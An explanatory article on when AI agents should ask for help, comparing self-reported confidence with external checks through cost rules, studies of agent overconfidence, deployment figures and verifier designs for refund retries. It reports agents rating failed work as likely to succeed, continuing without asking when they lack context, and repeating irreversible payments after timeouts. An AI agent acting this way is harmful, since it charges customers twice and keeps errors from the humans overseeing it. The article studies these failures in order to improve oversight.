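# When Should an AI Agent Ask for Help? External Checks Compared with the Agent's Own Confidence

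## What is an agent deciding when it defers?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a database query or a payment, and reading what they return. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists the ability to halt after a failure and return control to the user among an agent's core characteristics. *Deference* means stopping, asking, abstaining or handing over to a person instead of acting alone. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) points out that an agent that does not escalate when it is wrong spreads its errors at scale. Deferring too often is also a problem, because an agent that always escalates saves nobody any work.

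An agent's *trigger* is the signal that causes it to defer. The signal can be the model's own estimate that it may be wrong, or it can come from outside the model, for example from a failed test or a missing database record.

### A refund, step by step

A customer tells an online shop's support agent that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sketches a similar test task in which the agent has to verify the customer's identity, process a refund of at most 100 and send a confirmation. Afterward, the ticket's status should be "resolved" and the refund's status "processed".

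The case becomes harder with some ordinary complications. The account shows two kettles, one bought for 60 and one for 85, and it is unclear from the message which one broke. The agent can pick the more recent order, or it can ask. The identity tool then returns a match on the name but not on the email address, so the agent can carry on or pass the case to a colleague. Next, the agent makes the payment call, which sends the money out of the shop. If that call times out, the refund may or may not have gone through. The agent can retry and risk paying twice, query the payments database, or stop. Finally, it can write to the customer that the money is on its way and close the ticket.

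According to DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, every tool call, response or committed change contains an implicit choice to go ahead instead of asking for guidance. The agent's log would show the tool calls, but perhaps no separate step for deciding whether to ask.

The model works through a *harness*, ordinary software that runs its tool calls and controls what it sees and may do. A harness can block any refund above 100, whatever the model outputs. The *trajectory* is the full sequence of steps and tool results in one run. Anthropic distinguishes it from the *outcome*, the state of the environment at the end. The message to the customer is part of the trajectory, while the outcome is the row in the payments table, if there is one.

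### Two families of trigger

*Self-assessed confidence* is the model's own estimate of the chance that it is or will be right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways to obtain it, and three of them recur in work on agents.

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. The model writes "90%" next to its proposed action, which requires only text output and little extra computation. Token-based confidence uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the words it produced. In one variant, the developer shows the model a question with its own proposed answer and reads the probability it gives to the word "True". Token-based methods require access to these probabilities, which a closed commercial interface may not offer. To measure sample agreement, the developer runs the same step several times and counts how often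 the model makes the same choice. If four runs out of five pick the same kettle, the confidence in that choice is 0.8. Agreement is harder to count for actions than for answers, because two differently written database queries may return the same rows, and two identical calls may return different results if the environment has changed between them.

All three estimates come from the same model that chose the action. If it has misread the customer's message, it may well misread it in all five samples and give the result a high confidence score.

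An *external check* is a test of the work or the environment whose result does not depend on the model's opinion. The *verifier* is whatever carries out the check: a test suite, a database query, a proof checker or, as a weaker option, another model. Before the payment, the shop's software can check *preconditions*, for example that the order exists and the amount is within the limit. Afterwards it can check a *postcondition*, that the order has exactly one refund, of the right amount. An *invariant* must hold in every correct state, for example that total refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid. A tool error like the timeout is also an external signal, though nobody had to design it as one.

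Willison's *Building effective agents* quotes Anthropic's advice that agents should get "ground truth" from the environment at each step, through tool results or code execution, and may pause for human feedback at checkpoints or when they meet a blocker. Ground truth is easiest to get in programming because, as Lin and colleagues note, checking a program with tests or type checkers replaces some of the guesswork about whether it is right.

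A check's *coverage* is the share of possible failures it can detect. A query for the refund row will reveal a payment that never happened or happened twice, but not a refund for the wrong kettle, because the payments table doesn't record which kettle broke.

### The cost rule

Let $p$ be the probability that the next action will succeed, given everything known at that moment. Let $L$ be the cost of a wrong action and $c$ the cost of asking, and assume for now that the person who gets the question resolves the case. A right action costs nothing. Acting then has an expected cost of $(1-p)L$, and asking costs $c$ for certain. So the agent should ask when

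$$(1-p)L > c, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}.$$

With $L = 10$ and $c = 2$, the threshold is 0.8. At $p = 0.7$, the expected loss is 3 from acting and 2 from asking, so the agent should ask. At $p = 0.9$, the expected loss from acting falls to 1, so the agent should act. The threshold depends only on the ratio of $c$ to $L$. If $L$ were 100 and $c$ were still 2, it would rise to 0.98.

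DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive this rule for language-model agents and prove that no other threshold does as well when the estimate of $p$ is accurate. The idea goes back to Chow (1957), who treated machine character recognition as a statistical inference problem and assigned weights to errors, correct recognitions and rejections, where the machine declines to name the character. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, credit a 1970 paper by Chow with the standard form of the cost-based model, in which the machine abstains when the expected loss from a prediction exceeds the loss from rejecting. Machine learning researchers call this the *reject option*.

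To apply the rule, a trigger only has to place $p$ on the correct side of the threshold, so a bare "pass" or "fail" can be enough. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same threshold of 0.8 and notes that the decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

The assumption that the person is always right is less harmless, and *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) drops it. In the paper, a robot that has failed a task either carries out the repair that matches its own diagnosis or first asks a human one question. The answer is correct with probability 0.80, uninformative with probability 0.15 and wrong with probability 0.05. A right repair costs 1, a wrong one costs 11 and a question costs 3. If $p$ is the chance that the robot's diagnosis is right, acting without asking costs $11 - 10p$ on average. Asking first costs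 $6 - 1.5p$ on average, including the repair, which still depends on $p$ because the robot uses its own diagnosis when the answer is uninformative. The robot should therefore ask when $p$ is below about 0.59. If the human were always right, the threshold would be 0.7, so the robot should ask a fallible human less often. Doubling the cost of a question to 6 lowers the threshold to 0.24, and at a cost of 10 the robot should never ask.

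Lin and colleagues give the general version, known as *learning to defer*, in which the model hands over a case when its expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of the query. If the person is right with probability $q$ and their mistakes cause the same loss as the agent's, the condition becomes $p < q - c/L$. In the refund case, a reviewer who is right nine times in ten lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7. It follows that if a reviewer is no better than the agent on some kind of case, asking about it is never worthwhile, however uncertain the agent is.

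In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), the cost $c$ also includes waiting for a person whose attention is limited. If the answer costs 1, each period of waiting costs 0.25, and the person is free one period in four, the expected wait is four periods and $c$ is 2. A third option in the paper is to keep searching for the missing information. With that option, the best policy is to search until a certain number of attempts have failed and then submit the question. In the kettle example, the agent might look through earlier messages for a photo or an order number before asking anybody.

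Many organisations will not be able to measure a wrong refund and a minute of a colleague's time in the same unit. They can instead set the error rate they will accept on the cases the agent handles alone, or the share of cases it must handle. Franc and colleagues show that both approaches lead to the same kind of strategy as weighing the two harms directly, in which the agent defers when the expected loss on a case exceeds a threshold. The approaches differ only in how the organisation sets that threshold.

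### Misses and false alarms

No trigger measures $p$ directly, and every trigger makes two kinds of mistake. A *miss* is a failure that the trigger does not flag, and a *false alarm* is a success that it flags as a failure. With the costs above, a miss costs 10 where a question would have cost 2, so the avoidable loss is 8. A false alarm wastes 2. Up to four false alarms are therefore acceptable for each failure caught. This is equivalent to the 0.8 threshold, because if four out of five flagged cases would have succeeded, asking about all five costs 10, the same as letting the one failure through.

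Two properties of a confidence signal determine how often the agent makes these mistakes. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches the rate of success. If the agent is well calibrated, nine in ten of the actions to which it gives 0.9 confidence should succeed. *Discrimination* is how well the signal ranks successes above failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

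A signal can be perfectly calibrated and have no discrimination. Suppose the agent handles 100 refunds, gets 90 right, and reports a confidence of 0.9 every time. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but because 0.9 is above the 0.8 threshold, the agent never asks, and the ten errors cost 100. Lin and colleagues trace this point to older literature on forecasting, where DeGroot and Fienberg separated calibration from what they called refinement, and Murphy split a standard measure of forecast error into a part for reliability and a part for telling cases apart.

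By comparison, a hypothetical signal flags 16 of the same 100 refunds. Eight of those 16 are wrong, and the other 84 contain the remaining two errors.

| Confidence reported | Calibrated? | AUROC | Questions asked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on all 100 | yes | 0.50 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.5 on the 16, 0.98 on the 84 | yes | 0.86 | 16 | 52 |
| 0.90 on the 16, 0.99 on the 84 | no | 0.86 | 0 | 100 |

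The third row ranks the refunds as well as the second, but its estimates are too high, so they are all above the threshold and the agent never asks. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that overconfidence by a constant amount lowers the effective threshold by that amount. With a threshold of 0.8, an agent that overrates itself by 0.1 asks only when its true chance of success is below 0.7.

The third row can be fixed, though. A developer with a record of past refunds could see that a confidence of 0.90 really means 0.5, move the cutoff to 0.95 and recover the cost of 52. Franc and colleagues show formally that a score that only ranks the cases correctly is enough to build the optimal rule. No such adjustment can fix the first row, because its score is the same for every case and so doesn't rank them. For choosing when to ask, discrimination is harder to obtain than calibration, but an agent that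 applies the cost rule to its raw confidence needs both.

### How far a trigger moves the estimate, and when

A low confidence score and a failed check are both evidence about $p$, and the rule treats them the same way. Before any signal arrives, the refund agent's chance of success is 0.9 and it should act. If a check picks out those 16 refunds, a "fail" lowers $p$ to 0.5 and a "pass" raises it to 0.98. If low model confidence picks out the same 16, $p$ changes by the same amounts. External evidence is more useful than the model's confidence only if it moves $p$ further, or moves it in cases where the model's confidence doesn't change. The two signals can also overlap, since a model that reads the timeout message may lower its stated confidence because of it. In that case, the agent should not count the timeout twice.

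A check also has a cost. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* treats consulting an onboard sensor as a third action with its own cost and compares it with the other two in the same way. In the refund example, the signal saves 48 over 100 refunds, so it is worth obtaining if it costs no more than 0.48 per refund.

That figure holds only if the signal arrives before the agent sends the payment. Self-assessed confidence and preconditions are available before the first tool call, but a postcondition can't be checked until the payment call has run. By then some of the loss may already have occurred, and the agent is instead deciding whether to send the confirmation and close the ticket. In that decision, $L$ is the cost of leaving a wrong refund in place, and $c$ has to include the work of undoing it. A mediocre signal before the payment can therefore be more useful than an excellent one after it.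 Lin and colleagues make the general point that deferring can save the most before the agent commits to an irreversible action and may save less as side effects accumulate, so they count *earliness*, whether the signal fires while recovery is still possible, as an important property of an estimate in addition to its calibration.

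## How well do agents predict their own failures?

An agent can state its confidence before the first tool call, partway through a run or after the last step. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel et al., 2026) compared estimates from all three points on the same coding tasks. The study drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks. For each attempt, a second agent built on the same model estimated the probability of success.

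### Before, during and after a coding task

Before the work began, the assessor could read the issue and the repository. During the work, it read the coding agent's steps up to 25%, 50% and 75% of the run. Afterwards, it read the finished patch and the changed code. In a repeat of this final review, the assessor was prompted to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The table shows results for the estimates made before the work, after it, and after it with the bug-finding prompt.

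| Model | True success | Average estimate (before / after / bug-finding) | AUROC (before / after / bug-finding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% / 73% / 61% | 0.62 / 0.58 / 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% / 77% / 62% | 0.53 / 0.51 / 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% / 61% / 47% | 0.64 / 0.55 / 0.64 |

Every average is well above the true rate. Overestimates are also much more common than underestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of those for successful attempts were below 0.3.

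The ordinary review of a finished patch was also little better than chance at telling good patches from bad ones, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58. Estimates made before the work ranked patches slightly better for all three models, although the assessor had seen less. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a coherent-looking patch reassures the reviewer. For a task that involved adding a dark-mode option to the browser qutebrowser, the assessor first gave the agent a 45% chance of success, because it would need to know the exact name of a setting in another program. After reading the patch, the assessor raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

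That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the difference is weak. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. With 100 tasks, and only 22 successes for Gemini, the study is too small to show which moment is best for ranking. The gaps of 34 to 55 points after the work are far too large to be sampling noise, so the study does show overconfidence.

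Estimates made during a run fell as the work went on. Claude's average dropped from 58% at the first checkpoint to 17% at the last, GPT's from 67% to 47%, and Gemini's from 87% to 67%. These drops did little to distinguish failed runs from successful ones. The averages for the two groups stayed within 5 percentage points of each other throughout, and Claude's confidence fell slightly more in the runs that succeeded. If an agent asked for help whenever its estimate fell below 50%, a typical Claude run would trigger a question by the halfway point whether or not it was going well. Gemini is a partial exception, because its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 between the first checkpoint and the second.

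The researchers prevented the assessors from running code or tests so that they couldn't simply look up the result. The study therefore measures how well a model judges code by reading it, whereas a coding agent at work can usually run tests. It also measures a second agent's judgment, which may differ from that of the agent that did the work. Favouritism towards a model's own patches doesn't seem to cause the overconfidence. In a smaller comparison on 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, and all of the ratings were too high.

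### What the bug-finding prompt changes

In a task from the Open Library project, the coding agent had to make a search identifier appear in the output, and its patch failed. The ordinary reviewer had thought the one-line addition was sensible and gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer with the bug-finding prompt traced the data further, noticed that a later function would still drop the field, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

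To measure the gain, Kaddour and colleagues use expected calibration error (ECE). The estimates go into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by size, and the error is the average gap between confidence and success in each bin, weighted by the number of cases:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \big| \text{success rate}(B_m) - \text{mean confidence}(B_m) \big|.$$

The bug-finding prompt reduced this error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the price of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

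A reviewer that lowered its estimates for every patch would also get a better score here, because most of the patches were bad. GPT did roughly this. Its estimates fell by 0.12 on failing patches and by 0.11 on working ones, so it was no better at telling them apart. Claude's fell by 0.16 and 0.08, and Gemini's by 0.18 and 0.05, which suggests that those two models did find real faults. However, the gap between failing and working patches is not statistically significant for either model.

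Asking other models for their opinion was of limited help. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether an attempt would pass or fail, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

### Why recalibration doesn't fix the ranking

To correct overconfidence from past outcomes, a developer can use *Platt scaling*, a curve that turns the raw confidence $s$ into a new estimate:

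$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as + b)}}.$$

The developer chooses $a$ and $b$ to fit the known outcomes. As long as $a$ is positive, a higher raw confidence always gives a higher new estimate, so the order of the cases and the AUROC stay the same. When Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT's ordinary reviews, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01, much lower than with the bug-finding prompt, but the AUROC was still 0.58.

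A signal that ranks this badly can only be calibrated if its estimates stay close to the average success rate. Suppose the scores of good and bad patches follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.58 and a success rate of 35%, about 95% of calibrated estimates would lie between 0.23 and 0.48. If a wrong patch counts as a loss of 2 and a question as a loss of 1, the agent should ask whenever the estimated chance of success is below 0.5, which here means asking about every patch. Over 100 patches, the total loss would be 100, compared with 130 for accepting them all. A perfect ranking would reduce it to 65, because the agent would ask only about the bad patches. Recalibration therefore reduces the developer's loss from 130 to 100, and any further reduction requires a better signal.

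Lin and colleagues tested how many labelled runs recalibration needs, using a question-answering agent. With 25 runs, recalibration usually improved the calibration of the agent's stated confidence, and with 200 it almost always did. More labels did not improve how well that confidence ranked successful runs above failed ones. Training the model itself may improve this ranking. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small agent and raised its AUROC, which measures the ranking, from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85 on recorded runs.

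### Where stated confidence ranks well

An agent's confidence can be a useful trigger for asking for help because it is available early and takes little effort to obtain on any task, even when nobody knows how to write a check. On some tasks, it also ranks cases well by how likely the agent is to fail.

The best evidence comes from *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested five open-weight models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on expert-level exam questions and two sets of web research questions with hard-to-find answers. The agents searched the web, opened pages and stated their confidence at every step. The confidence they stated at the final step had an average AUROC of 0.85. Measures of agreement between eight runs took eight times as much computation and generally scored lower.

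Halfway through the run, however, the average was at most 0.60, and even 90% of the way through it was below 0.70. About 62% of the runs failed. If the average results held for 100 runs, a cutoff of 0.9 at the halfway point would flag about 93, including about 33 of the 38 that would succeed. The same cutoff at the end would flag about 54, of which 47 would be real failures, and miss the other 15 failures.

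Li and colleagues attribute the change to "path switching". In 87% of the runs on one of the web benchmarks, the agent dropped its line of search at least once, and on average it did so more than eight times. A confidence of 65% in the middle of a run may therefore refer to an approach the agent abandons two steps later. Li and colleagues recommend waiting for the final answer and restarting the task if confidence in it is low. In their tests, this produced more correct answers than making the agent stop and reflect during the run, for a similar number of steps.

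An agent that only reads web pages can wait, because a bad search leaves nothing to undo, but the refund agent can't wait until after the payment. The mid-run results were somewhat better for agents that change their environment. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents run commands on a computer, three models had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 at the halfway point and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end. Li and colleagues think this is because earlier commands constrain later ones, so the agent changes direction less often.

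These results look much better than the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found for finished patches. One likely reason is that these agents had seen more evidence about whether they had succeeded. A search agent that never found a page matching all the clues has good evidence that its answer is a guess, and an agent on Terminal-Bench has read the output of its own commands, while Kaddour's reviewers could only read the code. If this is the reason, a good confidence score partly summarizes external evidence and should get worse when that evidence is missing. Neither study isolates the effect, and the models and prompts also differ.

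A smaller study suggests that the usefulness of confidence depends on the type of task. *Does Confidence-Gating Work?* collected 2,004 decisions by two older models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Confidence was a useful signal on structured question answering, including school mathematics and general knowledge, but was of little use on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The paper treats this difference between domains as more reliable than its exact figures. Confidence ranked the Terminal-Bench runs fairly well, however, which suggests that "coding" is too broad a category.

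### Does confidence beat counting steps?

Failed runs are often longer than successful ones, because an agent that can't find a solution keeps trying until it runs out of steps. The harness always has the agent's step count, so a confidence score is useful only if it helps predict failure better than that count does alone.

Lin and colleagues tested this by fitting a simple model that predicts success from the step number alone. In their first task, HotpotQA, an agent answered questions by looking up articles in at most six steps. On 300 questions, the stated confidence of Qwen2.5-32B had an AUROC of 0.59, against 0.56 for the step count, a difference too small to be conclusive. On the same questions, the confidence of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer version of one of the models in Kaddour's study, was clearly better than the step count at ranking the runs. The step count was no better than chance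 for Gemini because nearly all of its runs were short.

The result reversed on ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent had up to 50 steps to complete chores. For Qwen3.5-9B, the AUROC was 0.53 for confidence and 0.76 for the step count. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.29 and 0.77, so relying on the agent's confidence would have been worse than ignoring it. Recalibration brought Llama's calibration error below 0.001 by giving nearly every case the same low estimate, which made the estimates useless for telling cases apart. Both models are small, and larger ones may do better on long tasks.

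*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) found a related problem in how researchers combine confidence scores. When it multiplied GPT-5.1's scores from every step of a run on ALFWorld, the product mostly reflected the run's length. The product gave an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96, and replacing the scores with random numbers gave 0.92 to 0.94.

All four of Lin's configurations also became more overconfident towards the end of a run. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B's confidence started 17 points too low and ended 32 points too high at the sixth step. These errors partly cancel when averaged over the whole run, so an overall calibration score understates them. A single recalibration curve corrected the average but left the late error almost unchanged. A developer using late confidence as a trigger would need to correct it separately for each stage.

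An agent's early confidence can also be misplaced. ALFWorld comes with a planner that computes the best route to the goal, so Lin and colleagues could identify the first step that moved the agent further from the goal. This step came about a third of the way through the run for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. Both models rated their confidence in it at about 85% on average. Only about one in ten of these runs succeeded. The others often failed because the agent used up its remaining steps correcting the mistake.

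### Doubt about the request

The agent can't find out from the payments database which kettle broke. A single confidence score isn't much help either, because it may be low when the request is unclear or when the request is clear but the job is hard. If the request is unclear, the agent should ask the customer. If the job is hard, it should perhaps just work more carefully.

Matsnev therefore had agents report two numbers at each step: their confidence in the next action and their uncertainty about what the user wanted. An agent had to ask for help if its uncertainty reached 0.5. The test used shopping and household tasks, with an important detail removed from half of them, as in "put a mug somewhere". The comparison agents reported a single confidence score and could also ask for help.

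The score was F1, which combines the share of questions that were justified with the share of unclear tasks on which the agent asked. Separating the two numbers improved F1 on the household tasks by 73%, averaged over five models. The results varied a lot between models. On the shopping tasks, GLM-4.7 asked a question on 83% of the unclear requests, while GPT-5.1 did so on only 11%. GPT-5.1 did better on the household tasks, where it asked on 48% of the unclear requests and 94% of its questions were justified.

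With the extra self-assessment, average task success over all the benchmarks fell from 28.6% to 27.0%. Matsnev found runs in which the agent spent most of its reasoning on whether the request was clear and little on the task. The gains may also be smaller in practice, because real customers leave things out in less obvious ways than a researcher who deletes a word.

Credit decisions can't be checked immediately either, because nobody knows yet whether the applicant will repay. *Stable Decision Routing in Agentic Financial AI via Self-Reported Uncertainty Signals* reports a test on 300 synthetic credit applications, in which a language model's own uncertainty determined which ones went to a human reviewer. The researchers altered the applications, with changes ranging from weak to adversarial. Routing by the model's uncertainty led to 69% fewer flips in the outcome than simple rules that sent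 a similar share to review.

Stability matters to a lender, who would struggle to explain why a trivial edit to a form changed how the bank handled it, but it is different from accuracy. A bank that sent every second application to review by serial number would have perfectly stable routing, yet its reviewers would see no more of the bad decisions than if the applications had been chosen at random. The researchers say they were aiming for a controllable handoff, not calibration.

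### How often deployed agents ask

Anthropic's 2026 study of agent autonomy gives some idea of how its coding agent, Claude Code, behaves outside benchmarks. The study compared how often Claude asked for clarification with how often people interrupted it, using 500,000 interactive sessions, according to captions that MarketNews reposted. On the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%, the software vendor Cosmic reported. Claude asked more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on simple ones, according to Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?*

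This pattern is encouraging because it suggests that the agent asks more often when tasks are harder. It is weaker evidence that the agent asks at the right moments within a task. An agent that asked at random in 16.4% of turns on hard tasks, and less often on easy ones, would produce the same figures. Counting misses and false alarms would also require knowing how each turn would have ended without a question.

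In Darwin AI's account of the study, 35% of Claude's stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 21% to gather diagnostic information and 13% to clarify a vague request. Many of these questions are about what the user prefers, which an agent can need to know even when it is confident that it could carry out either option. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context (32% of interruptions). At least some of those interruptions were probably misses, where the agent lacked something it needed and carried on without asking.

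Anthropic also reported that between August and December 2025, its staff's interventions fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled (figures reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026). A more capable agent needs less correction, so the drop doesn't show that Claude Code became better at recognising its own mistakes. Human oversight was also less common on harder work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that on Anthropic's public interface, some form of human oversight covered 87% of tool calls on simple tasks and 67% on complex ones.

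## How does an external check become a request for help?

To turn a failed check into a request for help, the agent or its harness needs a rule that separates failures the agent can repair from those it should pass to a person. The rule has to be based on what each signal proves, which is often less than it appears to prove.

### What each signal proves

Programs return an *exit code* when they end, and web services return a status code with each response. Some codes make clear what happened, such as 429, which means the service refused the request because too many had arrived. Code 500 means only that something went wrong inside the service, which may have carried out the request before it failed. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, compared these situations in a simulation with nine models and six services. After clear refusals, agents duplicated an action in 0.4% of runs. When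 the service returned a 500 after completing the action, six stronger models repeated it in 8% of runs and two weaker ones in 47%.

A success code can mislead too. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) notes that a service may return 200, the standard success code, after completing only part of a job. A passing test is also limited, because it covers only the cases somebody wrote. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) points out that a test will still pass after an edit corrupts a part of the file the test doesn't cover.

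Preconditions show whether an action is allowed or possible, but not whether it will work. *trajectory-judge* (2026) lists rules for a refund agent that could serve as preconditions: the agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy and confirm eligibility before it moves any money. The right response to a failed precondition depends on whether the agent or its environment was responsible for meeting it. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) separates what the environment must supply, such as valid authorisation data from a policy service, from what the agent must do, such as keeping refunds within the authorised limit. An agent can correct an amount that is too high, but it can't repair a policy service that is down.

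A postcondition is the most direct evidence about the outcome, provided that it is complete. Mansoor and colleagues write it as a condition $C$ on the state $S'$ after the action. For a refund of 85, it could be

$$C(S') = [\text{exactly one refund on the order}] \land [\text{amount} = 85] \land [\text{status} = \text{processed}].$$

A verifier that only looked for a refund row would accept a refund of the wrong amount.

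An invariant that holds is weaker evidence than one that is broken. For example, "refunds never exceed what the customer paid" holds even if the agent has refunded nothing. A broken invariant proves that something is wrong, but not which action caused it.

### The refund with a verifier

Suppose the customer has confirmed that the kettle bought for 85 is the broken one. The procedure for checking, retrying and handing over then has six steps.

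1. The harness reads the state. The order exists, the customer's identity matches, the refund is within the limit and the order has no refunds yet.
2. The agent sends the refund with an *idempotency key*, an identifier that lets the payment service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once.
3. The harness queries the payments database with a verifier that can only read, so repeating the query changes nothing.
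4. The verifier returns True if the postcondition holds, False if the service confirms that the attempt ended without a payment, and Unknown if the evidence doesn't settle the matter.
5. On True, the agent writes to the customer. On False, it resends the request with the same key, up to a fixed limit. On Unknown, the harness waits and repeats the query, up to a fixed deadline.
6. If the limit or the deadline runs out, the agent stops and hands the case to a colleague with the evidence.

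If the database shows two refunds or the wrong amount, another attempt could only make things worse, so the agent should skip to the last step.

The three-valued verifier and the check before each retry come from Mansoor and colleagues, but the handover does not. Their published algorithm returns "failure" if the result is still Unknown after the last attempt, even though the action may have succeeded. It also accepts a success response without checking the state, so it would miss the problem in their own example, where a half-finished job returns a 200 status. The procedure above therefore runs the verifier after every response.

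### Why a timeout can lead to two refunds

A timeout may mean that the request never reached the payment service, or that the service paid the refund of 85 but its reply got lost. If the agent resends the refund without a key, the customer may receive 170. Li tested a common setup in which client software automatically resends requests after timeouts and server errors. With this setup, the share of runs in which every required action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

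Reading the database before retrying a payment prevents a duplicate if the original payment is already visible. Li's six stronger models made a duplicate payment in 0.5% of runs when only the reply was lost, but in 56% of runs when the original request was still in progress, because the payment did not yet appear in the database.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) describes three situations that can produce the same "not found" result. Its scoring, applied to the refund, gives the following number of payments once everything has settled.

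| Agent's choice after "not found" | Request ended without effect | Request still running | Paid, but not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resend with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Resend with a different key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Leave unresolved | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a retry is justified only if a valid key protects it, or if reliable evidence shows that the original attempt has ended without effect and can't take effect later. An empty search result provides neither, so the verifier must be able to return Unknown. If it could return only True or False, it would have to return False for the missing row, and the agent would pay again.

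Li proves that, without a key, no amount of reading removes the risk. The proof compares two cases that begin with the same timeout at time $t_0$. In one, the request never runs. In the other, it runs after a delay $\delta$, and its effect appears in the database after a further lag $\lambda$. Until $t_0 + \delta + \lambda$, every read returns the same result in both cases. An agent that always completes the refund within time $T$ in the first case must resend the request by $t_0 + T$. If $\delta$ is longer than $T + \lambda$, the agent has seen the same evidence in the second case by then, so it resends there too and the customer gets two refunds.

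The agent can avoid this if it knows the longest time $\Delta$ that a request can stay in progress. It then waits until $t_0 + \Delta + \lambda$ before treating a missing row as False. If a request can take 90 seconds and new rows can take another 120 seconds to appear, a missing row is proof only after 210 seconds. In Li's simulation, all 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending still made a duplicate. Nearly all of them had allowed for the database's lag but not for the request's own delay.

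When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, a rule that assumed a limit of 120 seconds and added the database's lag got 99% of runs exactly right. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even assuming a limit of an hour got only 84% exactly right. Having the harness attach an idempotency key to every action got 94% exactly right with far less waiting. If a service has neither keys nor a known time limit and the check keeps returning Unknown, the agent should hand the task over.

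An agent may not reuse the right key, and a protocol may not require one. In *RetryBench*, GPT-5.6 Luna reused the original key in all 40 decisions when the prompt showed no other key, but in only 10 when the prompt also showed an invalid one labelled "Candidate recovery key". *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found that a checkout protocol called ACP requires a key in its ordinary web interface but not in its version for agent tools, where a repeated request could repeat the payment.

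Keys also expire. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) notes that a draft internet standard lets services keep keys for a limited period, so the longest gap between two attempts has to be shorter than that period. A handover can easily take longer. If a service keeps keys for 24 hours and a colleague doesn't approve Friday's retry until Monday, the old key no longer protects the customer. The harness should therefore read the state again after the colleague answers.

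Some services make repetition harmless without a key. In Li's simulation, the service rejects a second full refund of the same charge and returns an error. Repetition is more dangerous where a "refund" is a new transfer of money.

### How much verified tool calls helped

Mansoor and colleagues tested their method in 300 simulated runs with one model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. In one task, the agent had to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. The simulator injected timeouts, delayed updates, partly completed actions and conflicts with other changes. At the highest fault level, timeouts had a 35% probability and delayed updates 25%. Each cell in the table compares 25 runs of an agent that retried blindly with 25 runs of one that verified first.

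| Task and fault level | Task success (blind / verified) | Runs with a duplicate (blind / verified) |
|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% / 100% | 20% / 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% / 100% | 44% / 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% / 100% | 72% / 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% / 100% | 32% / 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% / 96% | 52% / 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% / 100% | 76% / 20% |

Duplicates fell in all six settings, and the reduction was statistically significant in four. Success alone is a poor measure here. In the invoice results, the blind agent succeeded in 96% of runs at the highest fault level but duplicated something in 76%.

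The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers told the blind agent to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. Li's results for lost replies show that strong models often check without help. With verification, 20% of runs still had duplicates, which shows that verification is limited by the information available to the verifier.

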